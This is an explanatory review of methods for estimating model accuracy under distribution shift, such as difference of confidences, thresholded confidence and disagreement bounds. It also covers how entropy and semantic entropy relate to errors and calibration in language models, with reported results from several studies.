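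Regression can improve accuracy estimates based on the difference of confidences (DoC), which is the drop in average confidence from in-distribution to shifted data. If overconfidence grows steadily with shift, accuracy falls more than confidence does, and multiplying DoC by a fitted slope above 1 corrects for this.

### The ImageNet experiments

Guillory and colleagues tested these estimates on 12 networks trained on ImageNet. They fitted the regressions on synthetic shifts (noise, weather effects and digital distortions), then predicted accuracy on six natural test sets, including newly collected photographs, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions. They also predicted accuracy on a second group of synthetic shifts, mostly blurs, and on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs selected to make ImageNet classifiers fail. The table shows the mean absolute error of the predicted accuracy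 in percentage points.

| Estimate | Natural shifts | Second synthetic group | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change from ID accuracy | 23.4 | 32.8 | 86.5 |
| Average confidence | 8.7 | 7.5 | 47.6 |
| DoC, read directly | 7.2 | 4.3 | 47.4 |
| DoC with regression | 5.0 | 3.9 | 38.8 |
| DoE with regression | 7.5 | 4.5 | 52.4 |
| Fréchet distance with regression | 11.3 | 3.8 | 71.3 |

Fréchet distance compares the network's internal features on the two datasets. It did as well as DoC on the second synthetic group, but on natural shifts it and the study's four other distance measures did worse than average confidence. Testing only on synthetic shifts would not have revealed this weakness.

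In the main result, DoC with regression cut the error on natural shifts by 46% relative to average confidence. That figure is based on the 9.2-point error reported for average confidence in the main text. The full results table lists 8.7 points instead, which makes the cut about 43%.

On natural shifts, the difference of entropies (DoE) came second among the regression methods. It did slightly worse than using the difference of confidences (DoC) directly as the estimated drop in accuracy, which needs no labelled shifts. Guillory and colleagues attribute DoC's advantage over DoE to the fact that DoC uses only the highest probability.

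The results for entropy also depended heavily on which shifts were used to fit the line. Fitting it on the second synthetic group instead gave DoE an error of 9.6 points on natural shifts, worse than average confidence. Fitting it on natural shifts and testing on the two synthetic groups gave errors of 14.6 and 18.6 points, compared with 5.8 and 4.3 for DoC used directly, without a fitted line. The accuracy lost for a given rise in entropy evidently differs between kinds of shift.

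DoC made predictions worse for two kinds of blur and did not help with a network trained on a combination of two synthetic distortion methods. Guillory and colleagues suggest that such training changes how the network responds to synthetic shifts, so a line fitted to those shifts no longer works for natural ones.

### Counting predictions above a threshold

Entropy can also be used to estimate accuracy without a regression. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), which scores each input by the model's confidence or by negative entropy. They choose a threshold so that the share of ID validation inputs scoring above it equals the model's accuracy on them. The estimated accuracy on new data is the share of new inputs scoring above the same threshold.

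If a model is right on 800 of 1,000 validation images, the threshold is the score that 800 of the 1,000 exceed. If 650 of 1,000 new images exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 65%. Some predictions above the threshold may be wrong, but on the validation data an equal number below it are correct, so the two kinds of mistake cancel. The estimate for the new data is right if they still cancel there, and too high if wrong predictions above the threshold outnumber correct ones below it.

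Garg and colleagues compared ATC with earlier methods after applying temperature scaling to each network. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points for some of their image tests.

| Data | Average confidence | DoC, read directly | ATC, confidence | ATC, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
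| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Living-17, same subgroups | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 26.1 | 25.7 | 14.5 | 11.4 |

Average confidence and DoC had similar errors here because temperature scaling had already removed most of the overconfidence on in-distribution data. ATC was much more accurate than both. Its estimates were least reliable on new subgroups, where a class contains types of object absent from training, such as unfamiliar species within a "bear" class.

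Neither confidence nor negative entropy is always the better score. *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation*, by Maaz, Qiao and colleagues, proves that with two classes both scores rank all predictions in the same order and so give the same ATC estimate. With three or more classes, the rankings can differ. Maaz and colleagues compared six scores on text datasets with up to 77 classes, found only small differences and recommended confidence. Entropy did better than confidence in most of the image tests by Garg and colleagues.

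### Why no estimate is right for every shift

Every method so far uses labelled ID data and unlabelled new data, which together are not enough to determine accuracy on the new data. Suppose a classifier diagnoses a disease whenever a scan shows a shadow. Half the patients in the ID data are ill. A shadow appears in 60% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, so 65% of scans are clear and the classifier is right 75% of the time. At a new hospital, 80% of scans are clear.

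One explanation is that only 20% of the patients there are ill, while the disease looks the same as before. The classifier is then right for 90% of the healthy patients and 60% of the ill ones, so its accuracy rises to 84%. Another explanation is that clear scans have become more common, but the risk of illness for each kind of scan, clear or with a shadow, is the same as before. In the ID data, 69% of patients with clear scans were healthy and 86% of those with shadows were ill, so accuracy falls to about 73%.

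The scans are the same at both hospitals, so the classifier's probabilities and entropies are too. Any accuracy estimate computed from them is therefore the same for both hospitals and wrong for at least one. If the relation between scans and illness can change freely, accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%.

Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy on new data can be determined only if the assumptions about the shift determine the probability of each label for each new input. This holds even with perfect knowledge of the ID distribution and unlimited unlabelled data. One common assumption is that these probabilities have not changed, which corresponds to the second explanation. One can then estimate accuracy by weighting each labelled ID example according to how common similar inputs are in the new data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under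 Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that real changes in population often occur together with faults in the data, which this assumption does not cover.

ATC also relies on an assumption, but it is harder to state. Garg and colleagues studied a simple two-class problem with one feature that always indicates the class and one that only correlates with it. They proved that ATC's estimate remains accurate when the strength of that correlation changes. If the range of the reliable feature shrinks instead, ATC overestimates accuracy.

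### Bounds from disagreement between classifiers

For deployment, a lower bound on accuracy may be more useful than an estimate that is right on average. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) derived such a bound in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, using a second classifier called the critic. They train the critic to agree with the model on ID data while disagreeing with it as often as possible on the new data. The critic is a linear classifier that takes the model's features or logits as input, so it is a simple alternative rule for labelling the data.

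The bound is

error on new data ≤ ID error + (disagreement on new data − disagreement on ID data) + sampling allowance.

If the model's ID error is 20%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of ID inputs and 27% of new inputs, the model's error on the new inputs is at most 20% + (27% − 2%) = 45%, plus the allowance. With 5,000 inputs of each kind and a 1% chance that the bound fails, the allowance is about 5 points, so accuracy on the new inputs is at least 50%.

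The bound holds if replacing the critic with the true labels would not make the difference in disagreement larger. This assumption can fail, but Rosenfeld and Garg defend it by arguing that the critic is chosen to make this difference large, while the true labels are not. They tested the bound on 11 image benchmarks. The results below exclude networks trained to make in-distribution and new data indistinguishable, because that training also restricts the critic.

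| Method | Shifts where accuracy was not overestimated | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10% | 10.9 points |
| DoC | 17% | 10.6 points |
| ATC, entropy | 29% | 6.7 points |
| Disagreement bound, logits | 99% | 14.9 points |
| Disagreement bound, features | 100% | 28.1 points |

ATC had the smallest average error of these methods but overestimated accuracy on 71% of the shifts. The older methods' overestimates also tended to grow as true accuracy fell, so they were least reliable when a warning mattered most. The bound avoids this, but its estimates are often far too pessimistic.

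*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) reduced some of that pessimism. Where new inputs resemble ID inputs, the critic is trained to both agree and disagree with the model on nearly the same data. *ODD* estimates where the two datasets overlap and limits the disagreement allowed there. This brought the bound closer to the true error while keeping it reliable.

### What happens when a model minimises its own entropy

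Entropy minimisation adjusts a model during use by training it on unlabelled new data to make its predictions less uncertain. Press and colleagues found that accuracy first rises and then falls as this training continues. In both phases, the network's features for the new images form tighter clusters. At first the clusters stay close to the features of training images from the same classes, but later they drift away, and accuracy declines.

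On ImageNet photographs with added noise, entropy minimisation raised accuracy on held-out images by 12.4 points. Accuracy still rose by 10.5 points when Press and colleagues removed from the adaptation data every image that the network had initially classified correctly, so the method does not work simply by reinforcing answers that were already right.

Low entropy after such training is weak evidence of accuracy, because the training lowers entropy whether accuracy rises or falls. Anyone who wants to compare entropy on in-distribution and new data should measure both before adapting the model.

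Press and colleagues instead estimate accuracy from how the predictions change during adaptation. They record the predicted labels for 1,000 new images, run 1,000 steps of adaptation and see which labels have changed. Each change counts for more if the network was initially confident about that image. They convert the total, called weighted flips, into an accuracy estimate using a curve fitted on ImageNet and some of its corrupted versions. They reason that adaptation changes few labels if the features already form clear clusters, as they usually do when accuracy is high.

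Over 23 datasets, the mean error was 5.8 points for weighted flips, 11.8 for ATC, 22.3 for DoC and 26.0 for average confidence. Confidence optimal transport (COT), which measures how much probability must move to turn one set of model outputs into another, had an error of 8.2. ATC was far better than weighted flips on some datasets, such as the ImageNet sketches, where its error was 0.2 points against 1.7. But on a set of deliberately obfuscated images, the network assigned almost full confidence to its answers and was almost always wrong, so ATC's error was 99.9 points.

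One of the 23 datasets, NINCO, contains only inputs from new classes, so no prediction on it can be right. Average confidence still estimated accuracy at 50%, ATC at 27% and weighted flips at 18%. When these methods are used to estimate accuracy on shifted inputs, unnoticed inputs from new classes will make the estimates too high.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods improve on ATC in many settings, but none is best in all of them. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) uses the logits directly because the softmax function discards their overall level. It learns reference points from labelled ID data that mark where in logit space predictions tend to be right or wrong. It then uses the reference points near each new input's logits to estimate the probability that the prediction is correct, and averages these probabilities to estimate accuracy. The table shows some of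 the paper's results as mean absolute errors in percentage points.

| New data | Average confidence | DoC | ATC | COT | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 6.6 | 6.4 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| Amazon reviews, changed subgroups | 3.7 | 2.2 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Office-31, changed image source | 38.7 | 34.5 | 41.6 | 11.4 | 7.8 |
| Research papers from later years | 9.1 | 3.7 | 25.3 | 12.1 | 1.3 |

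ATC has the lowest error on the first two datasets and the highest on the other three. On the research papers, even DoC is far more accurate than ATC, so good results on image corruptions are weak evidence for which method to use elsewhere.

Other methods correct each class separately. A model trained on unbalanced data is often overconfident when it predicts common classes and underconfident when it predicts rare ones. A single correction for all classes can balance these errors on ID data but will fail if the mix of classes changes. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) therefore fit a separate threshold, temperature or confidence difference for each predicted class. This reduced ATC's error from 4.4 to 3.5 points across 197 shifts in three image classification tasks.

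They also use entropy to estimate accuracy without labelled shifts. They score each prediction as 1 − H/ln K, which is 0 for a uniform prediction and 1 for a certain one, and choose the temperature that makes the average score on ID data equal the accuracy on that data. The average score on new data is then their accuracy estimate. This method assumes that the temperature, rather than a regression line, carries over to new shifts.

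Combining three estimators gave an error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. But this result uses different combinations for different tasks and metrics, so it may be optimistic for a user who has to choose one in advance. When the new data contained only the two rarest of ten classes, even the class-specific corrections left an average error of 21.7 points.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues intend their tool mainly for changes in how images are acquired, such as a new scanner, where the relation between confidence and correctness is likely to hold. For more severe shifts, they recommend labelling a small sample of the new data to check the estimate and, if necessary, refit the correction.

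## How the comparison applies to language models

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it acts as a classifier, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the prompt and the text so far. The entropy of these probabilities is the token entropy. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the maximum is 11.5 nats, but the entropy at most steps is far lower because the context makes nearly all tokens implausible.

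The newsgroup classifiers that Ovadia and colleagues tested had ten fixed classes and known training data, so it was clear which posts were in-distribution. The comparison is harder for generated text because many wordings can express the same answer, entropy depends on the answer's length and the sampling settings, and there is rarely an obvious set of in-distribution prompts.

### Wording and meaning

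*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France. If the model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy over these answers is 0.94 nats. Replacing "Rome" with "It's Paris" leaves the entropy at 0.94 nats, even though the total probability of Paris is now 0.9. Counting the two wordings as one answer lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats, which reflects only the uncertainty about the city.

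Kuhn and colleagues call this semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to detect wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They sample ten answers to a question, group them by meaning and compute the entropy over the groups. Two answers go in the same group if another language model judges that each implies the other in the context of the question. The standard version weights the groups by the probabilities the model gave to the answers. A discrete version uses each group's share of the samples, so it needs only the text, and it performed about as well.

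Here is the discrete version with five samples for each of two questions.

| Question | Sampled answers | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France? | Paris; It's Paris; Paris, France; The capital is Paris; France's capital is Paris | 1.61 | 0 |
| Capital of Australia? | Canberra; It's Canberra; The capital is Canberra; Sydney; It's Sydney | 1.61 | 0.67 |

All five answers in each row are worded differently, so the entropy over wordings is ln 5 = 1.61 nats in both rows. The French answers all have the same meaning, so their semantic entropy is zero. The Australian answers fall into two groups by meaning, one of three and one of two, so their semantic entropy is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.67 nats. With the French question as the baseline, semantic entropy rises by 0.67 nats, while entropy over wordings does not change.

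Small samples often miss rare answers. If a model gives one meaning 90% probability and another 10%, the true entropy is 0.33 nats, but five samples will all agree 59% of the time, and the estimate will then be zero. With ten samples, this happens 35% of the time. A fair comparison therefore needs the same number of samples for both sets of prompts.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. They reported AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random correct one. This measures how well the score detects errors, not unfamiliar inputs. Semantic entropy, which doesn't require training a classifier, averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy over token sequences. A classifier trained on the models' internal features scored 0.687, and it did worse when its training questions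 came from a different dataset.

The grouping can be wrong. When a model answered a question about a launch date with "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in others, the method counted two meanings and reported uncertainty. Semantic entropy also misses errors that a model repeats in every sample. Long answers need an extra step because two samples may agree on some claims but not others. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into single claims, generated questions about each claim and measured semantic entropy on the answers.

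### Length and sampling settings

The entropy of a whole answer adds up across its tokens. If each token has an entropy of 0.2 nats, a 10-token answer has 2 nats and a 50-token answer has 10. Dividing by length removes this effect, but it also removes any real tendency for longer answers to be less certain. Kuhn and colleagues found that dividing by length mattered a great deal on CoQA, where reference answers vary in length, and not at all on TriviaQA, where they are usually a word or a short phrase.

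Even the average entropy per token depends on the length of the output. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found that token entropy usually falls as the output gets longer, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. If unfamiliar prompts lead to longer answers, the extra low-entropy tokens pull down the average and can hide a rise in entropy. Comparing the same number of tokens from each answer avoids this.

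Response length can also distort the evaluation of uncertainty scores. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested eight uncertainty scores against seven automatic measures of correctness. When both the score and the correctness measure depend on length, the AUROC partly reflects that shared dependence, which changes how the methods rank. Using a language model to judge correctness reduced the problem most.

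Token entropy depends on the sampling settings, so these have to be the same for the baseline and the new prompts. Raising the temperature raises entropy, as it does for other classifiers. Nucleus sampling lowers it by discarding the least likely tokens and rescaling the rest. Some model providers return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, so entropies computed from them leave out the rest of the distribution. Kuhn and colleagues got the best error detection at a temperature of 0.5, which balanced accurate answers against varied ones. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and found that the details of sampling mattered little.

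### What instruction tuning does to entropy

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then usually tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Yang, Li and Holtzman measured how tuning changes the branching factor, which is e raised to the mean token entropy. Tuning typically divided the branching factor by 2 to 5, so entropy fell by 0.7 to 1.6 nats. At the start of an answer, the branching factor sometimes fell from 12 to 1.2, which corresponds to entropy falling from 2.5 to 0.2 nats.

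The training stage that reduced the branching factor most differed between two sizes of OLMo-2. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote stories, training on example responses cut the branching factor by 42%, and training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses cut it by 21%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the same stages cut it by 15% and 26%.

Accuracy generally does not rise enough to justify the lower entropy. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), instruction tuning raised the accuracy of six models by 3.7% on average and their expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1%. Adding the chat template, the standard formatting around a user's message, raised ECE by a further 2.7%. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) also reports that earlier work consistently found base models to be better calibrated.

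Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found the same pattern for meanings. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 evaluations, base models were almost always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but many tuned models were overconfident.

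The proposed explanation for base models' calibration starts from the loss they minimise. If a model puts 70% on its most likely answer but such answers are right only 60% of the time, lowering that probability would reduce its loss. Training should find this easy improvement, as long as the model can predict its likely answers before it starts writing. The argument does not apply to preference training, which uses a different objective, or to step-by-step reasoning, where the model cannot predict its answer in advance. Base models that reasoned through maths problems were underconfident, because their most common answer was usually right even though many samples gave a different one.

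The earlier limits on entropy at a given accuracy therefore apply to base models that give short answers. If such a model is wrong on 30% of questions, its mean semantic entropy should be at least 0.42 nats. A tuned model's entropy can be well below that. Comparing the entropy of a base model and a tuned one on unfamiliar prompts would mostly measure the effect of tuning, so each model needs its own in-distribution baseline.

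### A baseline from known training data

Outsiders don't know what most large models were trained on, and the training data cover so many subjects that few prompts are clearly new. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small model themselves. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, trained one to determine whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The training strings had up to 16 bits and the OOD strings had 128. They saved a copy of the model every 100 steps over 5,000 training steps and tested each copy on both kinds of string.

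On ID strings, entropy and log-perplexity (the average NLL per token) both fell as the model improved, and log-perplexity had a correlation of −0.94 with the accuracy score. On the 128-bit strings, falling entropy did not mean steady improvement. Log-perplexity correlated positively with accuracy, and the most accurate copy had one of the lowest entropies but one of the highest log-perplexities. Veličković and colleagues show entropy only as the colour of points on a plot, so they give no correlation for it.

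High accuracy, low entropy and poor log-perplexity can occur together. Suppose one copy is right on 60% of the long strings and always 60% confident, and another is right on 70% and always 95% confident. The second copy is more accurate and has lower entropy (0.20 against 0.67 nats), but its log-perplexity is worse (0.93 against 0.67) because its loss on each wrong answer is −ln 0.05, or 3.0 nats. Low entropy on unfamiliar data therefore shows high confidence, which can accompany either better or worse accuracy.

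In a wide class of language models, changing one bit in a long enough input barely changes the output probabilities. Veličković and colleagues take this result from Pasten and colleagues (2025) and use it to prove that a model which confidently copies one very long string must copy another wrongly, with almost the same log-perplexity. For example, a model that confidently copies a very long string of zeros will give almost the same output when the last bit is a one, and so copy that string wrongly. Its entropy must be almost the same for both copies. In their tests, the difference between the two outputs shrank as the strings grew, both for a small model and, less smoothly, for Google's Gemma 3 4B.

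### Prompts of known difficulty

For a large model, an alternative is to compare entropy on matched sets of prompts where the model's accuracy is known to differ. This tests whether entropy rises as errors become more common, although hard prompts are not necessarily unfamiliar.

In *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems*, Gamal Eldin (2026) gave three of Meta's Llama models 18 physics problems, six in each of three groups. The easiest were textbook problems. The middle group changed the laws of physics, for example by making gravity weaken with distance to the power 2.5. The hardest used changes so extreme that Gamal Eldin judged them outside any plausible training data. A larger test gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 1,000 maths problems at each of three levels. The table shows mean token entropy in nats, with accuracy in brackets.

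| Model | Easiest group | Middle group | Hardest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.339 (67%) | 0.361 (17%) | 0.357 (17%) |
| Llama 8B | 0.360 (67%) | 0.354 (0%) | 0.332 (17%) |
| Llama 70B | 0.091 (100%) | 0.103 (67%) | 0.102 (17%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.172 (95%) | 0.167 (82%) | 0.186 (62%) |

Entropy barely changed while accuracy fell sharply, but six problems per group is a very small sample. Gamal Eldin treated differences of up to 0.10 nats as negligible. The 70B model was the only one for which Gamal Eldin could rule out larger differences in every comparison. Even that is a weak test, because the model's baseline entropy was 0.091 nats and could have doubled without exceeding the margin. The 90% interval for the rise from the easiest to the hardest group is more informative, because it runs from about 0 to 0.022 nats, or at most a quarter of the baseline. The GPT-4o-mini test is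 stronger evidence, with entropy rising only 8% from the easiest to the hardest problems.

The averages cover every token in the response, which could hide a larger rise at the tokens that determine the answer. If there are 5 such tokens in a 200-token solution and their entropy rises from 0.1 to 1.5 nats, the mean rises by only 0.035 nats. Gamal Eldin acknowledges this dilution and does not report whether entropy separates right from wrong answers within each group.

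*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) compared the entropies of programs that passed and failed tests. Four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters wrote the programs in Python. On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two benchmarks of short functions, the entropies of passing and failing programs overlapped heavily, and the AUROC for detecting failures from entropy was between 0.52 and 0.64. None of 16 other scores computed from the generated programs exceeded an AUROC of 0.70 for any model.

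Choosing the lowest-entropy programs helped in some cases and hurt in others. QwenCoder passed 66% of MBPP+ tasks overall and 79% of those in its lowest-entropy quarter. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks require many software libraries, it passed 8% overall but none in its lowest-entropy tenth.

Average confidence also did not track accuracy across benchmarks. CodeLlama passed 46% of the tasks in MBPP+, 34% in HumanEval+ and 6.5% in BigCodeBench. Combining the reported figures for passing and failing programs gives an average token confidence of 0.92 for MBPP+ and 0.96 for each of the other two. With MBPP+ as the baseline, the model was more confident on the benchmarks where it passed fewer tasks.

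Rathnasuriya and Yang also compared two of the models with their base versions on MBPP+. Instruction tuning lowered OpenCoder's entropy on failing programs from 0.475 to 0.240 nats, and lowered it by a similar amount on passing ones. Its AUROC changed from 0.49 to 0.52, which is within the margin of error. DeepSeek-Coder's entropy on failing programs also fell, but its AUROC rose from 0.44 to 0.57. Tuning can therefore lower entropy without making it less useful for detecting errors.

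### The same question with and without its context

Asking a model the same question with and without supporting information gives a closely matched baseline, because only the information changes. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, van Buuren (2026) did this with 400 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. GPT-4o-mini received the whole paragraph, the first 50%, 30% or 10% of it, or none. For each version, van Buuren sampled ten answers of one to three words and computed the entropy over the distinct answers. This is close to semantic entropy, since such short answers leave little room for rewording.

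Entropy rose steadily as more of the paragraph was removed. The full paragraph reduced the model's entropy by about 81% compared with no paragraph. For a single question, this reduction is 1 minus the reciprocal of the entropy ratio, which is the entropy without the paragraph divided by the entropy with it. For example, if the entropy is 1.5 nats without the paragraph and 0.3 nats with it, the ratio is 5 and the reduction is 80%.

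Entropy also predicted accuracy better than confidence did, where confidence is the share of samples that gave the most common answer. With half the paragraph as context, entropy explained 24.3% of the variation in accuracy and confidence explained 18.6%, probably because confidence doesn't reflect how the other answers are distributed. Entropy was the better predictor at every level of partial context that van Buuren analysed, but most of the variation in accuracy remained unexplained.

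Some answers did not vary even without the paragraph. The model consistently and correctly named the Denver Broncos as the AFC's team in Super Bowl 50. It also consistently expanded "AFC" as "Asian Football Confederation", which was wrong in that context. Both answers have zero entropy. Without the paragraph, the model was consistently right on 54 questions and consistently wrong on 41, so consistency was poor evidence that an answer was right.

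Withholding context tests how a model responds to missing information, but an OOD prompt may be complete and still strange. Yang, Li and Holtzman tested strange inputs more directly by replacing the start of a text with random tokens. Entropy jumped, then fell as the model continued writing. In another test, they gave models a task, a partial plan and a message about how the plan was going. Entropy was higher after messages that contradicted the plan or contained random noise than after messages reporting the expected progress. The increase was smaller in more heavily tuned models, so tuning may reduce both the starting entropy and the rise.

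### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the entropy measure. Van Buuren measured variation between short answers, while Gamal Eldin averaged entropy over every token in long solutions. Farquhar and colleagues found that changing the measure can improve error detection on the same questions. Computing entropy over the final answers to Gamal Eldin's maths problems would show how much of the flat pattern comes from averaging over tokens.

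The tasks also produce different kinds of error. Removing a paragraph takes away the evidence for an answer, so sampled answers tend to differ. On a hard calculation or a long bit string, a model may instead apply the wrong procedure with confidence. Rathnasuriya and Yang found that about 45 to 90 of the 378 MBPP+ coding tasks, depending on the model, remained unsolved after 50 attempts at each. If a model makes the same mistake every time, even semantic entropy will be low.

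Their results also suggest that drawing several samples is not enough for programs, since the scores that used several samples also stayed below 0.70. But those scores compared the programs' text or token probabilities, and programs with different text can behave identically. Grouping programs by their outputs on the same inputs would be closer to semantic entropy.

Absolute entropy values are hard to compare because the models differ. The bit-string model learned a single task from scratch, while the other 2026 experiments mainly used instruction-tuned models released in 2024 or earlier. On the textbook physics problems, the mean entropy of the 8B Llama model was about four times that of the 70B model. This difference was far larger than any difference between problem groups within either model.
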